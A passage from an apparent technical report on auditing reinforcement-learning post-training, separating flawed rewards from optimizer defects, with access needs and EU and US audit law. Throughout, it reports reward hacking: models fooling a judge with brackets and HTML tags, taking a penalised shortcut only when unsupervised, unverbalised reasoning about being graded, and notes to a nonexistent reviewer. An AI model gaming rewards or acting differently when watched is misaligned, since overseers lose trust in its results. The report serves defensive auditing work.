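- A factor that depends on the policy, such as the group's standard deviation, changes the function that training maximizes or leaves the update with no effective objective.

The auditor also looks for missing factors, such as the outer discount weight, and for added terms, such as a KL penalty in the loss.

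A discrepancy found this way applies to every model that the code trains. But the derivation doesn't show how much the discrepancy changes behaviour, and the auditor can miss bugs and library defaults because they are analysing what the code appears to do.

### Run the code on a problem small enough to enumerate

An auditor can catch some of those errors by running the code. For example, a test policy might have a single weight and choose between a right and a wrong response of equal length. A group of four responses then has only 16 possible outcomes, so the auditor can run the code on each one and average the updates, weighted by their probabilities, to get the exact mean update.

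To find the true gradient, the auditor raises and lowers the weight by 0.01 and divides the difference in expected reward by 0.02. The results should be:

| Success rate | True gradient | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.152 | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.404 | 0.188 |

When the code doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the update is 0.75 times the true gradient in both rows, which is equivalent to changing the learning rate. When it does, the update is 1.69 times the true gradient in the first row and 1.62 times in the second, so the code gives relatively more weight to hard prompts. An auditor who tested only one success rate would miss this change in weighting.

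The symmetry test needs at least two weights, because any continuous update of a single weight is the derivative of some function. An auditor can try the test on Nota and Thomas's two-state task, where the answers are known. With γ = 0.9 and both weights at zero, the true discounted gradient is (0.1125, 0.1125), while code that omits the outer discount weight gives (0.1125, 0.125). Nudging each weight in turn in that code should reproduce the two unequal rates calculated earlier, 0.0625 and 0.05625.

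Enumeration matters even more for this test, because detecting the difference between the two rates by sampling would take tens of millions of episodes. Enumeration only has to cover the task's three possible episodes.

The toy problem must include the feature under suspicion. Nota and Thomas point out that omitting the discount weight changes nothing when episodes last one step, so a one-step problem would not reveal the omission. A test for clipping bias needs several gradient steps per batch, and a test for length bias needs responses of different lengths. A toy problem also won't reproduce rounding differences between the full-scale sampler and trainer. An update that fails the symmetry test isn't necessarily harmful.

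### Read the training logs

Existing logs can reveal whether a suspected mechanism was active in the actual run:

| Logged quantity | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens clipped, split by the sign of the advantage | Clipping removes many more negative contributions than positive ones, or the reverse | Clipping bias |
| Sum of weighted advantages in each group | The sum is not zero | Unequal length weights, or extra weight on successes or failures |
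| Lengths of right and wrong answers | Wrong answers keep growing after the reward levels off | Division by length |
| Gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities | The gap grows during training | Stale weights or rounding |
| Spread of each reward component within groups | A minor component varies most | Normalization that amplifies this component |

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) also suggests what to check first for each symptom. If the reward rises while test scores fall, Verma recommends examining the reward components separately and auditing behaviour. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

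The auditor can also use the logs to check whether the reward itself favours the unwanted behaviour, by comparing the scores of responses with and without it on the same prompts. For example, if a checker gives every wrong answer zero, the reward doesn't favour long wrong answers over short ones, so the optimizer is a more likely cause of the extra length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used a version of this check on models trained with PPO and learned reward models. They sorted responses into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward had risen within each range. On the question-answering dataset WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length. The rest came from writing longer responses, which the reward model scored higher.

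*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* introduces a related measure, which covers only responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt. It is the share of these responses that a stronger judge model classifies as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all responses, gains in reward are concentrated on hacking. The paper concludes from such results that training creates new failures. However, the measure does not show whether the starting model was already hacking on the same prompts, and it can't separate a flawed reward from an optimizer that amplifies the flaw.

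An auditor cannot establish the cause from logs alone. For example, wrong answers can get longer on average because only the hard problems remain unsolved. Tracking the same set of prompts over time reduces this source of error.

### Train on rewards that carry no information

The auditor can next train with constant or random rewards. Under GRPO, a constant reward gives every response an advantage of zero. If the model still changes, the cause must be something in the code other than the reward, such as a KL penalty, an entropy bonus, AdamW's weight decay or a bug. If the algorithm has no baseline, a constant reward can also reveal drift towards the sampler's probabilities. The auditor should give the constant reward once per response, because a positive reward at every step would favour longer episodes.

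A random-reward control can also reveal clipping bias, but not the effect of dividing by length, which averages out when rewards are random. An auditor could therefore see no problem in this control even if the division alone caused the long wrong answers.

Inverted rewards provide a quicker check on clipping. Wu and colleagues define them as 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, which reverses the sign of every GRPO advantage. The auditor can compute the gradient with normal and inverted rewards at the same weights and on the same batch. Without clipping or added terms, the two gradients sum to zero. If a component of the gradient is +0.5 with normal rewards and −0.3 with inverted ones, half their sum, +0.1, comes from clipping or added terms. This check misses the effect of dividing by length too, because that effect also changes sign.

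Random-reward controls need many seeds and must start from the same checkpoint as the original run. Another checkpoint with the same test score isn't a good substitute. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

### Keep the reward and replace the optimizer

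Best-of-n selection is the easiest replacement to run because it requires no training. If the selected responses show the misbehaviour more often than randomly chosen ones, the reward alone is enough to favour it. If they don't, the reward may still be the cause, because best-of-n explores much less than training does.

Suppose a model produces an exploit in one of every 100,000 responses. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples has about a 1% chance of finding it on a given prompt. At the same rate, a training run with 500 steps of 1,024 responses would produce the exploit about five times, and each success would make the exploit more likely. Training can also discover exploits in stages, by first making one step common and then finding the next.

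A more direct test is to train again with a simpler optimizer. For GRPO, the auditor could remove the division by length and by the standard deviation, and take one gradient step per batch so that clipping has no effect. Everything else should stay the same. *Agent-R1* (2025) took this approach in comparing PPO, GRPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ with matched prompts, tool formats and sampling settings, though it measured performance rather than misbehaviour. Reinforce++ reached relatively high accuracy but a much lower reward, which also included a score for format, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed part of the difference.

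*GARDO* (2025) applied the test to reward hacking in image generators. Removing the standard deviation from the advantage reduced hacking and largely preserved the high training reward. This suggests that the normalization contributed to the hacking in that setting.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in small grid worlds, including one where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Models trained with GRPO learned to take the shortcut. Models still took it under GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual actions taken from the same state. A small entropy bonus didn't help either, and one ten times as large made the models incoherent. The GiGPO result counts against coarse credit assignment as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the parts that GRPO and GiGPO share.

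Replacing one part of an optimizer at a time can mislead an auditor if the parts interact. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) trained a coding agent using software that split each attempt into a varying number of training samples. The original code calculated advantages separately for these samples and reached a validation reward of 35.0%. Calculating advantages for whole attempts lowered the reward to 33.1%, but adding a second change, normalizing the loss by attempt, raised it to 38.2%. An auditor who tested only the first change would have rejected a useful correction.

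### Keep the optimizer and repair the reward

In the last test, the auditor keeps the optimizer the same and trains with a better reward, such as a stricter checker. If the misbehaviour falls, the original reward contributed to it. If it doesn't, the change may not have fixed the reward.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, models had to decide whether to answer questions about images or refuse. The original reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Adding a comparison with reference answers reduced the hacking rate of a 2-billion-parameter model from 42.6% to 25.5%. Adding a further reward for mentioning visual evidence, checked by keyword search, raised the rate to 27.7%. The model could earn this reward by naming objects without using the image.

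The optimizer can also interfere with a repair. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that adding length penalties under GRPO often makes responses suddenly much shorter and less accurate. The amplification described earlier is one possible cause. If every answer in a group is wrong, even a small length penalty produces a full-size signal favoring short answers.

Certain repairs have little effect on some optimizers. *PROBE* (2026), which trains models to look for policy violations by AI agents, recalibrated its reward and raised training yield by 63% for GRPO and 78% for another method, GFlowNet. The change had less effect on DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, because it often didn't change which response in a pair ranked higher.

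A failure can also persist when neither the reward nor the update is wrong. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, the reward matched the designers' goal, but the smaller models learned to walk into water, which they misidentified as the goal. Each step deducted one point, so ending the episode after 5 steps lost fewer points than wandering for 40. The models had rarely found the real goal, so training had little chance to reinforce reaching it.

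### Combine the two repairs

The last two tests are more informative together. The auditor trains four versions of the model: the original, one with each repair, and one with both. Here are invented results for the share of responses that are long wrong answers:

| | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original optimizer | 30% | 24% |
| Repaired optimizer | 12% | 10% |

In this example, repairing the optimizer matters more than repairing the reward. Repairing the optimizer lowers the rate by 18 points with the original reward and by 14 with the repaired one, an average of 16. Repairing the reward lowers it by 6 points with the original optimizer and by 2 with the repaired one, an average of 4.

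The interaction is the difference between a repair's effect alone and its effect once the other repair is in place, which is 4 points for either repair (18 − 14 or 6 − 2). Separately, the repairs remove 18 and 6 points, a total of 24, but together they remove only 20.

Whether the two repairs interact depends on the scale the auditor uses. Repairing the reward alone multiplies the original 30% rate by 0.8, and repairing the optimizer alone multiplies it by 0.4. If these effects multiplied, making both repairs would give a rate of 30% × 0.8 × 0.4 = 9.6%, close to the 10% in the table. So the repairs interact when the auditor measures changes in percentage points, but hardly at all when the auditor measures proportional changes. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

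The remaining 10% is also hard to interpret without the rate before training. If the starting model already wrote long wrong answers 10% of the time, the two repairs removed the entire increase.

### Variation between seeds

These conclusions could disappear once the auditor accounts for chance. Suppose each figure in the table is the average of three runs, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% confidence intervals are then:

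- 16 ± 6.7 points for the average effect of the optimizer repair
- 4 ± 6.7 points for the average effect of the reward repair
- 4 ± 13.3 points for the interaction

Only the optimizer's effect is clearly different from zero. With a standard deviation of 13 points, its interval would widen to 16 ± 17.3, which includes zero, so even that effect would no longer be clear. The interaction is the hardest to measure because it combines the noise from all four cells. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the auditor would need about 49 runs per cell, or 196 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 4 points.

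The real variation differs greatly between experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a failure rate of 17.3% for the 32-billion-parameter coding models it trained, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three seeds. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies reward hacking on coding tasks, the standard deviation of a hacking rate reached 17.4 points.

An auditor can measure how much results vary between training runs by repeating the unchanged recipe with new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this and found that the variation was roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

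A few runs can give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20.

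Giving both methods the same seeds can reduce noise, but only if a seed affects them similarly. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared its method with DAPO on three shared seeds and found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 4.65). The gain is convincing, but pairing the seeds did not reduce the noise. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, higher than the 0.47 expected from unrelated runs, because DAPO did best on the seed where the new method did worst.

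### Published experiments that come close

No published study appears to have combined a reward repair with an optimizer repair and reported how the two interact in their effect on the rate of misbehaviour. An auditor could adapt the design used by Engstrom and colleagues, who tested all 16 combinations of four code details but measured reward rather than misbehaviour.

The closest experiment comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models on school maths problems with two rewards. One was a rule-based check, and the other was a score from a small language model, which the trained models learned to fool with extra brackets and HTML tags. They combined each reward with no regularization, a KL penalty, or gradient regularization, which steers training away from regions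 where the gradient is large. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 37.5% accuracy gave these results:

| | Language-model judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization raised accuracy by 65.9 points with the judge but by only 2.8 with the rule-based check, an interaction of 63.1 points. These figures each appear to come from a single run. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the interaction was 16.2 points, and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.8 points.

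Replacing the judge or adding gradient regularization recovers most of the lost accuracy. Replacing the judge alone gains 71.0 points, adding regularization alone gains 65.9, and doing both gains 73.8. An auditor who tried only one repair could therefore blame nearly the whole failure on the reward or on the optimizer, depending on which repair they tried.

In this case, the reward caused the misbehaviour. Without regularization, Ackermann and colleagues' optimizer was REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as a baseline, which follows the gradient of expected reward. Gradient regularization made the judge harder to exploit by changing the objective. A change to the optimizer can therefore prevent misbehaviour even when the original optimizer worked as stated.

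Singhal and colleagues asked whether PPO or the reward model makes responses longer, but changed only one at a time. On WebGPT, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens under standard PPO. Three changes on the PPO side (a stronger KL penalty, leaving out long responses and rescaling the reward) limited the average to between 120 and 128. Training the reward model on extra, randomly paired examples limited it to 139 tokens.

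They conclude that the reward model is the dominant source, partly because the remaining reward gains came mostly from length even after the changes to PPO. There is strong evidence that reward models score longer responses higher. But on this dataset, changes to PPO and changes to the reward model shortened responses by similar amounts, and no run combined them, so we can't tell how much their effects overlap.

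### When a repair only looks safer

A repaired optimizer may produce less misbehaviour only because the model learned less. Singhal and colleagues' three changes to PPO also reduced the gain in reward from 0.70 to between 0.32 and 0.40. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a stronger KL penalty reduced reward hacking but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. A KL penalty in *GARDO* also reduced hacking, but it lowered training reward by more than 10 points for the same amount of computing.

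To check for this, the auditor can save checkpoints throughout each run and compare checkpoints from the two runs that have the same reward. Suppose the original optimizer ends with a reward of 0.8 and 30% long wrong answers, while the repaired one ends with 0.6 and 12%. If the original run had 14% long wrong answers when its reward was 0.6, the repair accounts for only 2 points at equal reward, out of the 18-point difference between the final results.

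Equal reward is a poor basis for comparison if the misbehaviour itself earns reward, because one model could reach a reward of 0.6 by cheating and the other by solving problems. The auditor can instead compare checkpoints with the same accuracy on a trusted test, or at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Divergence matters because true performance can rise and then fall as a model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern with PPO, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) found it in legal reasoning models. Two optimizers could therefore look different only because one had moved further along the same curve. Equal divergence is also an imperfect standard, because optimizers differ in how much reward they gain for the same divergence.

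Auditors often use small models because training them repeatedly takes less compute, but the results may not carry over to large ones. The earlier comparison of GRPO, DAPO and RLOO in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* used an extreme reward that gave 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. DAPO's hacking rate was 67.2% with 2 billion parameters, far above GRPO's, but 45.5% with 8 billion, the lowest of the three.

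The benefit of a reward repair also changed with model size. In the same paper's main refusal task, comparing answers with references reduced hacking by 17.1 points (40% of the original rate) at 2 billion parameters, 4.6 points (24%) at 8 billion and 6.4 points (35%) at 32 billion. If an auditor can do only a few large runs, first repeating the most important comparison at two or more smaller sizes would at least show whether the result is stable.

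## What records and access does such an audit need?

An outside auditor usually starts with nothing but the released model. The six tests need more than that, and they need different things:

| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the released model | Measure how often the misbehaviour occurs |
| The starting model and later checkpoints | See whether the starting model already misbehaved, and when the behaviour grew |
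| Training logs, with sampled responses and their rewards | See which mechanisms were active and whether the reward favoured the behaviour |
| Reward code, with samples from the starting model | Run best-of-n selection |
| Optimizer code, with its settings and library versions | Derive the update and run it on a toy problem |
| The ability to rerun training | Train on random rewards, replace the optimizer, repair the reward, or make both repairs |

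More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has the optimizer code can run the toy problem without any weights, training data or reward code. Downloading an open model's weights provides far more material, but an auditor can't tell from them whether the code divided by response length.

### Why outputs rarely settle the cause

Suppose two developers start from the same model. The first uses a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, with an optimizer that divides each response's contribution by its length L. The second uses rewards of +1/L and −1/L with plain REINFORCE. In both runs, a 1,000-token wrong answer contributes −0.001∇log π to the update. If the runs also sample the same responses, they have identical weights after every step.

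The first developer has a faulty optimizer and the second has a faulty reward, but no test of the outputs, weights or checkpoints can tell the two models apart. The auditor has to read the code, or at least logs that record the reward before the optimizer changes it.

Models can also behave well in training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin would expose the habit, but an auditor would need the training levels to learn that the coin had always been on the right.

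Reading a model's written reasoning helps an audit only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of reasoning about being graded, and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized".

Outputs sometimes strongly suggest their cause. When Claude Mythos Preview addressed notes to a reviewer who did not exist, a reward that scored such notes was an obvious possible cause. Long wrong answers don't point to one cause, because several flaws in the reward or the optimizer could produce them.

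### What a series of checkpoints adds

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in the first 400 training steps and then stays level until step 1,000. Its wrong answers average 800 tokens at the start, 900 at step 400 and 2,400 at step 1,000. An auditor with only the final model could see that its wrong answers are long, but would need the earlier checkpoints to see that nearly all the growth came after accuracy stopped improving. In the experiments described earlier, this happened under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO.

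Something else could explain the same timing, such as a new set of training tasks at step 400, so the auditor also needs a dated record of changes to the tasks, the reward and the code.

A checkpoint from step 400 also reduces the compute needed for reruns, because the auditor can branch from it and repeat only the steps in which the behaviour grew. The checkpoint must include Adam's running averages as well as the weights. With common settings and gradients that are mostly noise, Adam's typical step for a weight is about 23% of the learning rate. If the averages restart from zero, the first step is the full learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The branch could then differ from the original run for a reason unrelated to the repair under test.

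### What European law asks about training

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep, including the training techniques, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". *Annex IV*, the list for high-risk AI systems, has almost the same phrase. *Annex IV* also requires test logs and signed test reports, but these cover tests of the finished system, not the training run.

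The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Annex XI into a form that providers may use. The form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key design choices. Its sample answer names the Adam optimizer and the loss for pretraining. For the later stage, it gives the type of data, the number of passes over it and a broad aim ("to align the model with human values" and make it more useful), but no algorithm or loss.

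A provider could follow this sample honestly and still omit the effective objective. The sentence "We use reinforcement learning to maximize the share of correct answers" would accurately describe what the developers designed the model to optimize for, even if the code gave hard prompts extra weight, penalized long wrong answers too little and applied a KL penalty with the wrong gradient. The rule covers the design, and the provider may not know that the code departs from it.

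The relevant details would fit within the word limit, as this entry of fewer than 40 words shows: "GRPO with 16 responses per prompt; advantages divided by the group's standard deviation; loss averaged within each response; clipping from 0.8 to 1.2; eight gradient steps per batch; k3 penalty in the loss with β = 0.01." An auditor could derive most of the mechanisms in the earlier sections from those details. Annex XI's mention of "key design choices" arguably covers them already, but nothing in the form prompts a provider to list them.

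The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* reserves the entry on training for the AI Office (the Commission's body for general-purpose AI) and national authorities, who receive it only if the AI Office requests it. The public doesn't see the entry, and companies that build products on the model aren't entitled to it. Providers that sign the code also agree to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, but this commitment doesn't cover the logs and checkpoints behind the documentation.

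The Commission can go further and evaluate a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission may do so when its requests have not produced enough information, or when its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.

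The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what that access may include:

- application programming interfaces and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state during use

Access may extend to everything the provider's employees can access. That is broad enough for most of the tests in the previous section, if "source code" includes the training code. But the regulation does not name training logs or intermediate checkpoints, and hosting infrastructure is not the same as the computers that train the model. The regulation's list is open-ended, so the Commission could ask for access to these too, but it can't obtain a checkpoint that the provider has deleted.

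### What American state laws would reach

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Starting in 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the act, which requires a published framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model. Neither document has to state a training objective. The audit would cover the optimizer only if the developer had made a relevant promise. For example, if the developer had promised in its framework to test the reward code before every run, the auditor could ask for proof. A faulty update rule would not count as a deviation if the framework didn't mention training code.

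The auditor's access could be wide, because it covers all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. However, the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still read the code and run a toy problem on the developer's machines.

State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a copy of the report with its trade secrets removed, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The act does exempt any full version that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently thought officials might sometimes obtain one.

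The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a similar framework and similar reports. The transparency report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and risk assessments, among other things. After a serious incident, the developer must explain why it qualifies as one and describe it in a "short and plain statement", which need not identify the cause. The act also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that sincerely misdescribed its optimizer would probably not violate either rule.

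California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says its transparency reports cover capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, third-party evaluations and mitigation measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds that the three states impose closely matching core duties, and that only Illinois adds an independent audit.

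### What developers have disclosed

Developers have voluntarily published some of what these laws leave out. DeepSeek published GRPO's formula, which let other researchers see the division by response length, and later described the corrected KL penalty it used for DeepSeek-V3.2. These disclosures help an auditor derive the parameter update, while OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o release helps only to identify a suspect reward.

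Even with a complete formula, the auditor still needs the code that ran, because the two may differ. For example, the five PPO libraries divided by length, but their formulas did not include that step.

Anthropic has disclosed errors in such code. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported the fault that let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research adds that the fault went unnoticed for a long time and also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

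An auditor who studied only the optimizer would have missed all three cases. In its account, Redwood does not explain how Anthropic discovered the errors, but it proposes two ways to catch them.

One check is to read 100 random examples of the exact text that reaches the reward code. If 8% of episodes are faulty, there is a 99.98% chance that at least one will appear among the 100. Redwood puts the smaller Opus 4.6 error at below 0.01% of samples, so 100 examples would have at most a 1% chance of including it. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 30,000 examples or more.

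The other method can handle such numbers because a program can run it. The program changes the reasoning in a sampled episode, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. The same check would work for any other text that the reward is supposed to ignore.

Redwood estimates that noticing the larger fault in the earlier models should have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of weeks. These estimates are rough, since the post describes its reconstruction of the company's internal workings as speculation. The arithmetic on the 100 examples doesn't depend on them, but it holds only if the reader knows what to look for and the examples come from every kind of task. A commenter on the post quotes a statement that the fault was confined to computer use,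 office work and a few science and maths environments. If so, a sample drawn only from coding tasks would have missed it.

### Trade secrets, cost and changing code

Developers have commercial reasons to keep training details private, and publishing every reward function could help people find ways to exploit the model. Anthropic removed text from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview where it judged that publishing it would aid misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It gave the removed text to an internal review team.

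The developer could allow an audit without publishing anything by running the auditor's toy problem on its own computers and returning only the average updates. The auditor could tell from a few of these averages whether the code gives hard prompts extra weight, but would learn very little about the training data or the reward.

This arrangement works only if the developer runs the same code that trained the model. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character, can help establish that. If the developer deposits the hash of each code version with an outside party during training, the auditor can later confirm that the files match. The EU's form already suggests a hash as proof of authenticity, but for the released model, not the training code.

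Cost is a weaker objection to keeping records than to repeating training. Suppose a run has 500 steps, each with 1,024 responses of 5,000 tokens. Storing each token with the probabilities the sampler and the trainer gave it takes about 12 bytes per token, or 31 gigabytes in total. A checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter model with Adam's running averages takes about 360 gigabytes, so 20 checkpoints take 7.2 terabytes. That is a modest amount of storage for a company that can train such a model.

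An audit can also need many reruns. The earlier example needed 196 to detect a small interaction. Records can reduce the number. For example, if the settings show one gradient step per batch, clipping had no effect and the auditor doesn't need any reruns to test it.

The hardest practical problem may be that developers change the code while a model is training. Suppose a run averages the loss within each response for 700 steps, then divides by a constant for the last 300. The final code would pass the test for length bias, even though most of the training used the faulty version. The log therefore has to record which versions of the reward code, optimizer code and settings each step used. Redwood suggests concentrating some checks on the parts of training that most influence the final model, such as the end, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error occurred.
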